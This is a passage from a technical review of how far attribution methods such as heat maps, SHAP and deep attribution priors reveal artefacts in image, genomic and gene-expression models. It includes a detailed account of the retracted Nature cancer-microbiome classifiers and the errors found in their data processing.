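Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested whether it could tell which kind of model had produced each explanation from the remaining 60. The divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, so 0.5 means that the explanations contain no usable information.

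The researchers planted an artefact (a small square, a stripe or noise) in two sets of simple computer-generated shapes. Integrated Gradients heat maps scored 0.72 to 0.83 on flat shapes and 0.99 to 1.00 on three-dimensional ones. For three-dimensional images that lacked the artefact and belonged to a class unrelated to it, the classifier was still at least 98% accurate, and a person would see nothing suspicious in the heat maps.

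Heat maps can therefore contain traces of an error that people don't notice. But the classifier had learned to detect the error from 140 models, half of which had it. A developer who doesn't know what the error is cannot train such a classifier. A classifier trained on many different artefacts might recognise a new one, but this experiment did not test that.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the measures in the 2022 X-ray study. They compared ideal heat maps, which highlight the stripe for a faulty model and the shape for a sound one, with heat maps of pure noise. The known-error measure gave 1.000 for the ideal maps and 0.965 for the noise, and the cause-for-concern measure gave 0.991 and 0.996. Measures that barely distinguish perfect explanations from random ones are a poor basis for judging real ones. The same measures varied much more in the X-rays, from 0.13 to 0.81 for a known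 error, so this weakness may be less severe there.

### Why the conclusions differ

The studies disagree partly because they tested different methods. The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues did not include SHAP, which performed best among the methods for explaining an existing model in experiments by Sun and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues. Sun and colleagues also found that gradient-based methods performed poorly. Their results for Guided Backprop, the only heat-map method that both X-ray studies tested, agree with the high rate of false alarms in the earlier study.

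The studies also set different standards. Zhou and colleagues counted any attribution outside the altered region against a method, but Sun and colleagues did not, because their models could also use real signs of an enlarged heart. A heat map that highlighted both the tag and the heart could therefore pass Sun's test and fail Zhou's.

Sun and colleagues examined only images that contained a visible artefact, and they knew where it was. Adebayo and colleagues also had fairly good results under those conditions. They drew their negative conclusion about images without the artefact, blur, and people who had not been warned. Sun and colleagues tested none of these, and they leave experiments with people to future work.

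So attributions can help expose an error in an image model when the artefact is compact and visible, the developer examines images that contain it, and the attribution method suits the artefact's shape. Even then, the developer has to realise that the highlighted region matters. These conditions weaken the premise that people can spot errors in images, and so reduce the contrast between images and genes.

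### Watermarks that light up whatever the model has learned

A heat map may highlight an artefact because the artefact stands out in the image. Clark and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one training set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a confounder. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it did not help predict the label. A third set had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each kind of data and tested them on all three.

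| Training data | AUC with confounded watermarks | AUC with balanced watermarks | AUC without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on confounded data relied on the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the label. The networks trained on balanced data showed no such drop. A useful debugging tool should distinguish these two kinds of network.

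To see whether attributions could do so, Clark and colleagues gave all the networks the same test photographs, with and without a watermark. They divided the average attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole photograph. The ratio was typically about 2 with a watermark and about 1 without one. This held for all three kinds of network and all five attribution methods, which included Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP.

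The researchers then calculated R², the share of the variation in this ratio that a given factor explains. The presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation, and the type of training data (confounded or balanced) explained only 2% to 3%. When they included the networks trained without watermarks, the training data explained 8% to 31%, but this increase would not help a developer. Attributions to watermarks were highest in those networks, even though they could not have learned to connect watermarks with dogs.

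The heat maps also resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network. In another test, the researchers reversed the colour coding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures were the same and the networks were about as accurate as before. But with the version of SHAP and one of the other methods, adding a watermark now lowered the attribution in its area. Integrated Gradients did the same for networks that had trained with watermarks. This may be because its formula, with a baseline of zero, tends to give a large score to a pixel with a high number, whatever colour that number represents.

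Artefacts that affect a whole image gave similar results. Clark and colleagues trained networks to distinguish animals from vehicles after darkening half the animal photographs and brightening half the vehicle photographs. Their AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the label. Yet for four of the five methods, the attribution to lightness depended mainly on the test photograph's lightness rather than on whether the network had learned to use it.

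These results cast doubt on some well-known successes. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation to produce a heat map for a model that distinguished horses from cars. The heat map highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class. Many people took this as proof that heat maps reveal what a model has learned. Clark and colleagues used the same method with the same settings and found that it highlighted a watermark even when the network had learned nothing from it. The 2019 heat map usefully drew attention to the watermark, but it was not good evidence that the model relied on it.

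A report that attributions found an error is more convincing if it also tests the model separately. DeGrave and colleagues did this by swapping the X-ray markers, and their result would be valid even if the heat maps had highlighted the markers only because they were bright.

Clark and colleagues used one standard type of network and each method's default settings. Other combinations may do better, and Sun and colleagues' results suggest that SHAP applied to patches might be one of them. The ratio also ignores whether an attribution is positive or negative. The watermark should usually push a confounded network's prediction towards "dog" but might push a balanced network's either way, and the ratio can't show this difference. Gene tables have no edges or bright patches, so the results don't transfer directly to genomic models.

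### Planted variants in a genetic model

*Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* (Reynolds and Pan, 2025) planted signals in data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Its neural networks predicted the height of about 300,000 people from more than half a million genetic variants, places where people's DNA commonly differs. A person has zero, one or two copies of the less common version of each variant.

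The researchers added 400 synthetic variants, each with a weak statistical link to height, in four groups of 100. In the additive group, each copy of a variant is associated with the same change in height. In the dominant group, one copy has the same effect as two, and in the recessive group, a variant has an effect only when there are two copies. The last group consists of 50 pairs that predict height only in combination (epistasis). The researchers then ranked all the variants by global importance and counted how many of the synthetic ones were in the top 1%. For comparison, they ran a standard genetic analysis that tests each variant separately for a linear relationship with height.

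| Type of synthetic variant | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | Standard linear analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dominant | 99% | 39% | 99% | 83% |
| Recessive | 15% | 1% | 24% | 0% |
| Epistatic | 20% | 20% | 21% | 0% |

Attributions can therefore find weak signals among hundreds of thousands of features, including some that the standard analysis misses. But they missed most of the recessive and epistatic variants, and the top 1% contains 5,530 variants, far too many for a person to check.

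To estimate how many highly ranked variants were just noise, Reynolds and Pan trained another network on the real variants and an equal number of decoys. Each decoy was a copy of a real variant with its values shuffled between people, so it could not predict height except by chance. They assumed that the top of the ranking would contain about as many useless real variants as decoys. If there are D decoys and R real variants among the top K, then:

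precision = 1 − D/R

The simple gradient had a precision of 0.92 in the top 1%, so about 900 of the 11,703 variants were decoys. Integrated Gradients had a precision of 0.77, or 0.85 with SmoothGrad. In the top 20%, precision was only 0.24 to 0.36, depending on the method.

They also trained ten networks with different random starting weights and orders of the training data. For a typical variant, the standard deviation of its importance across the networks was 38% to 46% of its average importance. Simple gradients were the most stable and had the best overall score for recall, precision and stability.

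This experiment measures how well attributions recover signals that predict height, not whether they help anyone recognise an artefact. It is still relevant to artefacts because Reynolds and Pan generated the synthetic variants from people's heights. These variants therefore have no biological effect, and a network would treat an artefact with the same statistical link to height in the same way. The result for additive variants suggests that such an artefact would rank in the top 1% if it affected a single feature. But it would be one of thousands of variants, and its score would not distinguish it from a genuine one.

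The decoys don't solve this problem, because a confounded variant can predict height much better than a shuffled copy. Suppose people from two regions of Britain differ in average height because of diet, and also in how often they carry a certain variant. The variant would predict height without affecting it, and the precision measure would count it as a success. Reynolds and Pan reduced this risk by including only unrelated white British participants, but they did not adjust for differences in ancestry within that group.

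None of these experiments planted an artefact in gene-expression data. Researchers could imitate the courier's delay by slightly changing the readings of several hundred storage-sensitive genes in most patients who responded to a drug. They would confirm that a model relied on the change, then show its gene list and a sound model's to leukaemia specialists who did not know which was which.

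## The retracted cancer microbiome classifiers

In 2020, Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues at the University of California San Diego reported in *Nature* that almost every type of cancer has its own mixture of microbes. They searched for microbial DNA in 17,625 samples of tumours, normal tissue and blood from The Cancer Genome Atlas, and measured how much came from each of 1,993 genera (groups of related species). Models trained on these measurements could distinguish each of 32 types of cancer from all the others, most with 95 to 100% accuracy. Some models needed only a blood sample. The study was key to the founding of a start-up, Micronoma.

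*Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024. By then other papers had cited it 610 times, according to Retraction Watch. The retraction notice cites *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023), a reanalysis that found two serious errors in the data.

Even with correct data, the accuracy figures would have been hard to interpret. Only 79 of the study's 18,116 samples came from patients with adrenocortical carcinoma, a rare cancer of the adrenal gland, so a model that always predicted "no" would be 99.6% accurate. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer (2023), in *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure*, point out that after the strictest filtering of suspected contaminants, only 5 of the 33 models were significantly more accurate than always making the same prediction. The adrenal model, one of the five, detected 96%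 of the cases and wrongly flagged only 0.2% of the other samples.

### Human DNA counted as bacteria

Sequencing machines read DNA in short fragments, called reads. Poore's team started with the reads that the Atlas had failed to match to the human genome. The program Kraken compared these reads with 59,974 microbial genomes and assigned a read to a microbe if the two shared an identical stretch of at least 31 DNA letters.

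Gihawi and colleagues compared the leftover reads from three types of cancer with a more complete human genome, published in 2022, and found an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample, depending on the cancer.

Kraken could mistake human reads for bacterial ones because many of the microbial genomes were unfinished drafts, and some drafts contain pieces of human DNA labelled as bacterial. The database did not include the human genome, so Kraken could not classify any read as human. Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* that the contaminating pieces are often sequences that the human genome repeats many times, so even a single one in a bacterial genome can match tens or even hundreds of thousands of reads from one sample.

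Gihawi's team tested this explanation on a bladder tumour. With a database that contained only *Streptococcus* genomes, some of them drafts, Kraken assigned 1,434,287 pairs of reads to *Streptococcus*, but 98.1% of these reads also matched human DNA. Adding the human genome to the database reduced the number of pairs to 10,792. When the database contained finished bacterial genomes and the human genome, only one *Streptococcus* read remained. Across 156 bladder samples, the average *Streptococcus* count fell from 560,000 to 36.

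This error made the counts wrong, but it doesn't obviously explain why the models were so accurate. A blog post, *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* (2023), argues that human reads from different cancers are unlikely to differ enough to produce such a strong signal for every cancer type.

### A normalisation that marked each cancer type

Several sequencing centres had contributed to the Atlas, so Poore's team normalised the counts to remove batch effects. They first used Voom, a method designed for gene activity, which converts counts to logarithms. Zero has no logarithm, so Voom replaces it with a small positive number before the conversion. They then used supervised normalisation (SNM) to adjust the values for technical differences such as the sequencing centre.

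Suppose no sample contains a certain virus and Voom converts every zero to 3.080. SNM then subtracts 0.001 from one centre's samples and adds 0.001 to another's. If the first centre handled nearly all the patients with one type of cancer, the value 3.079 now identifies that cancer, even though no sample contains the virus.

Something similar seems to have happened with *Hepandensovirus*. In the raw data, only one of the 17,625 samples had any reads from this virus, and it had two. All 79 adrenocortical samples had zero. After normalisation, 71 of those 79 had exactly the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low. A rule based on this value alone would find 90% of the adrenocortical samples with at most 77 false alarms. Poore's team replied that a difference of 0.006 in the normalised values was not significant, but their models could place a cutoff between any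 two values, however close.

Gihawi and colleagues then tested whether such marks were enough to produce accurate classifiers. They selected 66 genera and 12,803 tumours for which every raw count was zero, filled in the normalised values, and ran the original team's code. The resulting models had a median sensitivity of 94% and median specificity of 90%. For 14 of the 32 cancer types, the AUC was at least as high as in the original study.

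They could not say exactly where the normalisation had gone wrong. SNM also tries to preserve differences related to a variable that the user specifies. That variable was the type of sample, such as tumour or blood, but some critics assumed it was the type of cancer, as the blog post acknowledges in a correction. The post's simulation still shows how the method can fail. Its data had four batches and no real difference between two invented diseases. SNM worked well when the diseases were unrelated to the batches. But when one disease was more common in some batches and SNM received the disease labels, the normalised samples clustered by disease.

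A random held-out split could not have revealed the marks, because the team had normalised the whole data set together, which is a form of leakage. A held-out set of 30% of the samples would have included about 24 adrenal cancers, about 21 of them with the value 3.078874655. The model would have classified those 21 correctly for the same wrong reason as in training. Training the model on the raw counts would have shown that *Hepandensovirus* was useless.

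### The original authors' defence

Four months before the retraction, Sepich-Poore (who had earlier published as Poore), McDonald and colleagues defended the original conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (2024). They trained new models separately on data from each of seven sequencing centres. They reasoned that if the adjustment for centres had created the signal, models trained on a single centre's raw counts should do worse than models trained on the normalised data. The raw and normalised data gave equivalent AUCs, and the two kinds of model relied on similar genera.

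They also found human DNA in only 583 of the database's 59,963 genomes, about 1%. Removing all 145 genera that included an affected genome made no clear difference to the models' performance. They attributed the critics' much lower counts mainly to the newer human reference genome, which did not exist in 2020. That is a fair defence of the team's conduct, but it doesn't show that the original counts were right, since a read that matches the newer genome is probably human.

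The comparison within centres is their best evidence. It suggests that normalisation did not create the whole signal, but it does not show that the signal came from microbes. Each centre received tissue from many hospitals, and hospitals specialise in different cancers. Gihawi, Wood and colleagues later divided the data by centre in the same way and predicted the type of cancer from the name of the institution that had supplied the tissue, with a median AUC of 0.92 (*The Landscape of Microbial Associations in Human Cancer*). A model could therefore do well within a centre by recognising hospitals from their contaminants, much as the pneumonia network recognised them from their X-rays.

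Austin and Korem (2025), in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, raised a different objection. Both had also worked on the 2024 defence. They argue that an absent microbe can acquire an informative value without any leakage, and they demonstrate this with a common transformation called the centred log-ratio:

transformed value = ln(xⱼ / g)

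Here xⱼ is the share of the sample's reads that belong to microbe j, with a tiny constant added so that it is never zero, and g is the geometric mean of all the shares in that sample. In the simulation, the constant was 0.000001 and one microbe was absent from all 100 samples. The typical g was 0.018 in one group and 0.0009 in the other, so the absent microbe's value was about −9.8 in the first group and −6.8 in the second, which separated the groups perfectly. The transformation uses no labels or other samples, so this value carries real information about the rest of the sample, but none about the absent microbe.

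The same transformation reproduced three of the four suspicious patterns the critics highlighted, including *Hepandensovirus*. For one of the three, the genus *Nitrospira*, Austin and Korem found that the raw counts already differed between cancers, although the critics had said they did not. An association between an absent microbe and a disease therefore does not prove leakage. But this transformation gives each sample a value that depends on that sample's mixture of microbes, so it does not explain why 71 adrenal samples had the same value to nine decimal places. The information about the rest of the sample also came from counts that the first error had distorted. Austin and Korem state that they have neither validated the original study nor ruled out leakage.

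### The retractions and later evidence

The retraction notice states that expert reviewers considered the criticisms and the authors' responses, and confirmed that some findings were affected and that the corresponding conclusions "are no longer supported". All the authors agreed to the retraction. Knight still maintained that the paper's major conclusions were true, according to *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* in Becker's Hospital Review.

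More than a dozen other studies had used the same data. In one of them, Leandro Hermida, Michael Gertz and Eytan Ruppin had predicted patients' survival and response to drugs. After the *Nature* retraction, they reanalysed their data with updated methods and could not reproduce their results, so they withdrew the paper, as they explain in their *Retraction Note* (2025).

Some links between microbes and cancer survived the reanalysis. Ge and colleagues found more than 1,000 reads from human papillomavirus, a known cause of cervical cancer, in 50 of 64 cervical tumours. In *The Landscape of Microbial Associations in Human Cancer*, Gihawi and colleagues examined 8,908 British patients with 22 types of cancer, using data with weaker batch effects. Only the model for colorectal cancer did significantly better than always giving the same answer, and 95% of its positive predictions were correct.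 Across all the models, the median share of positive predictions that were correct was 18%, although the median AUC was 0.85.

Work reported in 2026 agrees with this narrower picture. Technology Networks' *Computational Tool Identifies Host-Microbe Signatures in Cancer Genomic Data* describes PRISM, a tool that tries to separate real microbes from contaminants. In nearly 4,400 tumours, it found the strongest signals in microbe-rich parts of the body, such as the mouth and gut, and very little in many other cancers. *Intratumoral bacteria are immunosuppressive and promote immunotherapy resistance* checked estimates of bacterial levels in mouth tumours against a separate laboratory method for detecting bacteria. Estimates from Poore's method had no correlation with the laboratory results (−0.03), while those from another analysis of the Atlas data correlated at 0.73. The evidence now favours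 real microbial differences in a few cancers and contradicts the claim that nearly every cancer has its own signature.

### How the critics became suspicious

Poore's team had published importance scores for each genus in their models, and these scores helped expose the errors. In the adrenal model, *Hepandensovirus* scored 9,431 and the next-highest genus only 973. *Hepandensovirus* infects crustaceans, and Steven Salzberg, who co-wrote the reanalysis, called it "a shrimp virus" when speaking to Retraction Watch. The name alone would tell most readers nothing, and some might take it for a liver virus.

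In their letter on pan-cancer microbes, Gihawi and colleagues looked up where scientists had found the most important genera. The table gives some of the results.

| Type of cancer | Most important genus | Where it lives or what it infects |
|---|---|---|
| Bladder | *Leucothrix* | Seaweed |
| Cervical | *Velarivirus* | Grapevines |
| Colon | *Tritimovirus* | Cereals |
| Prostate | *Ignicoccus* | Hydrothermal vents on the sea floor |
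| Eye (uveal melanoma) | *Thalassomonas* | Coral |

A genus's habitat is feature metadata, a fact about the feature that is not in the patients' data. The critics looked up habitats one genus at a time, whereas some newer methods build such facts into the explanation itself. Knowing the habitats made the lists easy to judge, as one would expect from Weinberger and colleagues' argument.

But the habitats did not prove that anything was wrong with the models. A sea microbe might have contaminated a laboratory's chemicals, Kraken might have misidentified human reads, or the normalisation might have created the signal. Gihawi and colleagues write that the implausible genera were not in themselves "a fatal flaw" but led them to look more closely. For *Hepandensovirus*, the raw counts ruled out the first two explanations and left normalisation, because no adrenal sample had any reads assigned to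 the virus.

Some researchers saw the strange genera and did not suspect an error. One study that reused the data proposed a 15-microbe signature for breast cancer survival that included *Methanothermus*, which lives in very hot water at deep-sea vents. The critics also had an unusual advantage, since one of their laboratories had developed Kraken.

### If the artefact had fallen on familiar microbes or genes

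The artefact also affected familiar microbes. When Ge and colleagues checked 4,550 samples, they found that the original average counts for *Streptococcus* and *Staphylococcus* were about 1,600 and 24,000 times too high, respectively. Both genera commonly live on or in people, so looking up their habitats would not have revealed the error.

A model can also perform poorly even when its most important feature is plausible. The most important genus in the liver cancer model was *Orthohepadnavirus*, which includes the hepatitis B virus, a well-known cause of liver cancer. But only 40% of the model's positive predictions were correct, and it was no more accurate than always giving the same answer.

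In their 2024 defence, Sepich-Poore and colleagues repeated some of their analyses using only 184 bacterial genera that an independent study had found in tumours, and the models could still distinguish cancers. This rules out shrimp viruses as the explanation, but not differences between hospitals, which could affect ordinary skin and mouth bacteria too. If a model relied on those differences, every genus on its list would be one that could plausibly live in the human body, so the error would be harder to spot.

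The critics' most useful clue was that the classifiers relied on organisms that don't belong in a human sample, such as a shrimp virus. They would have had no such clue if the features had been human genes, which all belong there. If the normalisation had marked the genes that respond to storage or to Ficoll, a leukaemia specialist could have read the whole list without seeing anything that odd.

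Checking the raw data would still have worked. A gene with no reads in any sample can't help predict a disease, whatever its function. Weinberger and colleagues dropped genes with mostly zero readings when preparing their data, and that step would have removed such a gene before training. For genes with real readings, a developer could compare the values before and after normalisation and look for differences between patient groups that appear only afterwards. That comparison requires no knowledge of what the genes do, but it would miss the courier's delay, which was already in the raw readings.

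## Explaining a gene's importance by facts about the gene

Knowing where the microbes live helped the critics of the cancer microbiome classifiers, and biologists know comparable facts about genes. Some genes mutate often in leukaemia, some control other genes, and some have expression levels that rise and fall with those of hundreds of others. Weinberger and colleagues proposed training a second model to learn which of these facts are associated with high importance. A developer could then check whether a network relies on sensible kinds of genes, instead of judging thousands of genes by name.

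### MERGE, a linear predecessor

Su-In Lee's group had already tried a simpler version of this idea. In *A machine learning approach to integrate big data for precision medicine*, Lee, Celik and colleagues (2018) measured the activity of about 17,000 genes in leukaemia cells from 30 patients and tested 160 drugs on the cells. They analysed the 53 drugs that had worked against at least half of the samples, which gave about 900,000 gene-drug pairs. With so many pairs, some will look related by chance, and others because of confounders such as batch effects. The team wanted to find the genes whose link to a drug was likely to be biological.

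Their method, MERGE, gives each gene j a score:

scoreⱼ = v₁d₁ⱼ + v₂d₂ⱼ + v₃d₃ⱼ + v₄d₄ⱼ + v₅d₅ⱼ

Each d is a fact about the gene:

- d₁ measures how strongly the gene's mutation rate in AML exceeds what chance would produce.
- d₂ is the gene's "hubness", the number of connections it has in a network that links genes with related activity.
- d₃ records whether biologists know that the gene regulates others.
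- d₄ records whether leukaemia patients often have extra or missing copies of it.
- d₅ is its level of methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that tends to silence genes.

Each v is a weight that applies to every gene. The algorithm learns the weights from the drug data, so that genes with high scores tend to be associated with many drugs. Hubness got the largest weight. Methylation got a negative weight, which makes sense because a silenced gene's activity provides little information about a patient.

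The associations that MERGE ranked highest recurred more often in 14 leukaemia cell lines and in 12 further patients than those ranked highest by four standard methods. Lee's team also trained on 12 samples from one batch and tested on 12 from another, which is a harder test than a random split. MERGE's predictions were at least competitive with those of three other methods. A laboratory experiment supported the high ranking of one gene, *SMARCA4*. When the team raised the gene's activity in a cell line where it was very low, the cells became more sensitive to two chemotherapy drugs.

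So facts about genes can help to find markers that hold up in new data. But MERGE favours the kinds of genes that are associated with many drugs, and an artefact can produce such associations too. Lee and colleagues point out that a gene associated with drugs of many unrelated types is more likely to reflect a confounder. They therefore checked separately whether MERGE's top genes were specific to drugs that work in the same way, and found that they were more specific than the genes chosen by the other methods. That check relied on facts about the drugs, because the five facts about the genes could not have made the distinction on their own.

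### Attribution priors and DAPr

To use such facts with a neural network, Weinberger and colleagues built on attribution priors, which are penalties on a model's attributions. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to make its prediction error as small as possible. With an attribution prior, training minimises a sum:

prediction error + λ × Ω(attributions)

The penalty Ω grows as the attributions depart from what the developer expects, and λ sets its weight. The first attribution prior required a person to mark, for each example, which features should not matter, which nobody can do for 15,000 genes.

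Erion and colleagues showed that a vaguer expectation can be enough. For gene activity they used this penalty:

Ω = Σ Wⱼₖ (āⱼ − āₖ)²

Here āⱼ is the global importance of gene j, and Wⱼₖ measures how closely genes j and k are related in a biological network. The penalty discourages large differences in importance between related genes, and adding it reduced the error in predicting responses to cancer drugs.

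Such penalties change the model as well as its explanations. When Erion's team required neighbouring pixels to have similar attributions, accuracy on a set of small photographs fell from 93% to 85%. But the penalised model was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one on very noisy versions of the photographs.

In the deep attribution prior, or DAPr, the developer doesn't have to specify how important each gene should be. One network, f, predicts the patient's drug response from gene activity. A second, much smaller network, g, predicts a gene's importance from mⱼ, the metadata for gene j. Training minimises:

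prediction error of f + λ × Σᵢ Σⱼ |aᵢⱼ − g(mⱼ)|

The importance of gene j for patient i is aᵢⱼ, and the sums run over patients and genes. Training alternates between the networks f and g. One step holds g fixed and adjusts f to predict well and keep its attributions close to the values g predicts. The other step holds f fixed and adjusts g to match f's attributions more closely.

If the patients' data lead f to rely on several hub genes, g learns to predict that hubs are important. The penalty then pushes f to rely on other hubs too, including some that the data alone support only weakly. Pooling evidence across genes of the same kind in this way can help when there are far more genes than patients.

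The output of g depends on the gene but not on the patient. One of the four reviewers of the paper by Weinberger and colleagues considered this a serious flaw, because different genes can drive the same disease in different people. The formula uses a sum of absolute differences, which is smallest at the median, so if a gene matters for 5% of patients and has an importance of zero for the rest, the best single value for it is zero. Training then penalises f for using the gene even in the 5% for whom it matters, although f can still use it if the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty. The review summary recommended acceptance but asked Weinberger and colleagues to address the assumption that a gene has the same importance for every patient.

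The same property affects debugging. If only a few patients' samples waited for a courier, the penalty would tend to reduce f's use of storage in those patients, which might help. But if f used storage anyway, little would push g to reflect that.

### How g explains the importance of a gene

The network f has millions of weights, but g is tiny. According to the *Supplement to Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge*, the leukaemia version of g has five inputs and two hidden layers of five and three units, which comes to about 50 parameters. Its inputs are the same five facts that MERGE used.

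A developer can apply an attribution method to g as to any other model. Suppose g predicts an importance of 0.9 for a gene, compared with 0.3 for the average gene. The attributions might divide the difference of 0.6 into 0.4 for hubness, 0.15 for mutations and 0.05 for the gene's regulatory role. This is a second-order explanation because it relates a first-order attribution, the gene's importance for the drug prediction, to facts about the gene.

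A partial dependence plot shows how g responds to one fact over its whole range. To plot hubness, a developer sets it to the same value for every gene, leaves the other facts unchanged and averages the predicted importance. Repeating this for many values of hubness gives a curve. In the leukaemia model, importance did not rise with hubness at first, but then it did. The curve for mutations had a similar shape, while the curve for methylation eventually fell. MERGE could not have found these bends because its score is a weighted sum.

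Hubness accounted for most of the importance that g predicted, as it had in MERGE. Weinberger's team took their hubness values from the same source as MERGE, which weakens this agreement as evidence.

### The experiments

The first experiment used "two moons", a standard artificial task in which a model must separate points on two interlocking crescents. Each point has two coordinates, and Weinberger and colleagues added up to 1,000 features containing only noise. The metadata for each feature were its average and standard deviation. The network trained with DAPr performed better than an ordinary one.

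A reviewer objected that this task was trivial by design, because the metadata of the two useful features differed clearly from that of the noise features. The experiment does show that g can learn such a difference, but the noise features were unrelated to the label, unlike artefacts that cause trouble, which are correlated with it. If one of the extra features had leaked the label in the training data, f would have relied on it and g would have learned that features of its kind are important.

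The other two experiments used real data. One predicted the level of amyloid-β, a protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease, from 12,326 genes in 1,742 samples. The other predicted how well dasatinib worked on cells from 217 leukaemia patients. The researchers trained two controls, a plain network and a DAPr network whose metadata were random noise. The *Supplement to Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge* adds results from earlier, exploratory runs with other attribution methods.

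| Network | Error, Alzheimer's data | Error, dasatinib |
|---|---|---|
| DAPr with expected gradients | 0.67 (standard error 0.13) | 0.786 (0.065) |
| Plain network | 0.78 | 0.938 |
| DAPr with noise as metadata | 0.82 | 0.915 |
| DAPr with Integrated Gradients | 0.786 (0.159) | 0.844 (0.080) |
| DAPr with gradient times input | 0.772 (0.142) | 0.898 (0.103) |
| DAPr with simple gradients | 0.779 (0.134) | 0.946 (0.090) |

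The error is the average squared difference between prediction and truth. Because the researchers rescaled each outcome to a variance of 1, guessing the average for everyone would give an error of about 1. The dasatinib network trained with DAPr therefore explained about 20% of the variation between patients, and the plain network about 6%.

For Alzheimer's, the improvement of 0.11 over the plain network is smaller than the standard error of DAPr's result. It also disappears with the other three attribution methods, whose errors of 0.77 to 0.79 match the plain network's. The improvement of 0.15 for dasatinib is more convincing, but it would be only about 1.6 times its standard error if the plain network's error was about as uncertain as DAPr's and the two were independent. Researchers usually look for at least 2. The best ordinary network came closer to DAPr, with an error of 0.838.

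Overlapping standard errors don't prove that the methods are equally good. The two networks may do well or badly on the same groups of test patients, in which case comparing them within each group could reveal a consistent difference. A reviewer asked for a statistical test for this reason. The choice of expected gradients may also have made DAPr look better than it is. The supplement gives performance as one reason for that choice, and if the researchers measured performance on their test patients, the errors in the first row would be slightly too low.

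Biological metadata gave lower errors than noise in both experiments, which suggests that the content of the metadata matters and not just the presence of a penalty. But these experiments measured how well the networks predict. The researchers also interpreted g only for the leukaemia data, and a reviewer criticised the lack of an interpretation for Alzheimer's. Interpreting g for Alzheimer's could have shown whether it relied on the data about extra and missing gene copies in leukaemia patients, which the Alzheimer's network reused. An explanation based on those data would have been hard to defend.

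### How a faulty network could get a reassuring explanation

Weinberger and colleagues suggested that such explanations would help developers find errors, but in these experiments they neither planted an erroneous pattern nor found one. They judged the leukaemia explanation by whether it agreed with existing knowledge, a test that a faulty network could also have passed.

All five leukaemia metadata describe biology, so the explanation has no term for an artefact caused by blood storage. As one reviewer wrote, "you can only interpret what you include". If the 400 degradation genes in the invented example are hubs, regulators and frequent mutators about as often as other genes, g will predict much the same importance for them as for the rest. Its explanation would then look similar whether or not f relied on the storage artefact.

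The explanation also describes g, which may differ from f. A developer could look for genes that are much more important to f than g predicts. This might work for a concentrated artefact, such as a single gene that reveals the patient's sex. It would help little with the 400 degradation genes, because each contributes only 0.01.

Training penalises f for differing from g, so it is partly responsible where the two agree. A developer who finds that important genes tend to be hubs can't tell how much of that pattern comes from the patients' data and how much from the penalty. The explanation may still be an accurate summary of the trained network, but it isn't independent support for the network, as it would be if training had not used g.

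The metadata could even lend support to an artefact. For example, Lee and colleagues describe FLT3 as a hub and a regulator that mutates often in AML. If FLT3 ranked highly only because a network had learned to recognise Ficoll-treated samples, the second-order explanation would still relate its importance to these three facts about leukaemia.

Hubness, which mattered most in the explanation, is the fact most vulnerable to laboratory artefacts. The hubness scores come entirely from gene activity in leukaemia patients, whereas mutation frequencies come from DNA, so a delay that degrades RNA has little effect on them. The scoring algorithm predicts each gene's activity from a small set of other genes, and a gene's hubness depends on how often the algorithm uses it to predict others. If storage time accounts for half of the variation in each of the 400 degradation genes, and nothing else connects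 them, any two of these genes will have a correlation of 0.5. A gene that tracks storage time closely would be useful for predicting hundreds of others, so it would score as a hub.

Good evidence shows that artefacts have this effect on gene networks. In *Addressing confounding artifacts in reconstruction of gene co-expression networks*, Parsana, Ruberman and colleagues (2019) used two methods to build networks from the activity of 5,000 genes in eight human tissues, with 304 to 430 samples per tissue. They then removed the broadest patterns of variation, which they expected to be mostly artefacts, and rebuilt the networks. The corrected networks had far fewer connections, and those built with one of the methods also had fewer hubs. In most tissues, a smaller share of the remaining connections were false, judging by whether the two connected genes shared a known pathway. Correcting only for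 the standard RNA quality score made no visible difference.

Parsana and colleagues warn that their correction can also remove real biology, especially when samples differ as much as cancer and normal tissue do, so some of the lost hubs may have been genuine. But the more common forms of batch correction may leave false hubs in place. *Higher-order correction of persistent batch effects in correlation networks* reports that these methods adjust each gene's average and spread, and that false correlations between genes can survive the adjustment. For example, if storage times varied widely within one hospital, giving each gene the same average in every hospital would not stop the storage genes from rising and falling together there.

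Hubness is falsely reassuring only if the artefact also affected the samples used to calculate it. A fault in one laboratory's equipment probably did not affect those samples. Slow delivery of blood is more likely to have done so, because Dvinge's team found signs of it across public leukaemia data.

### Later methods that train with feature metadata

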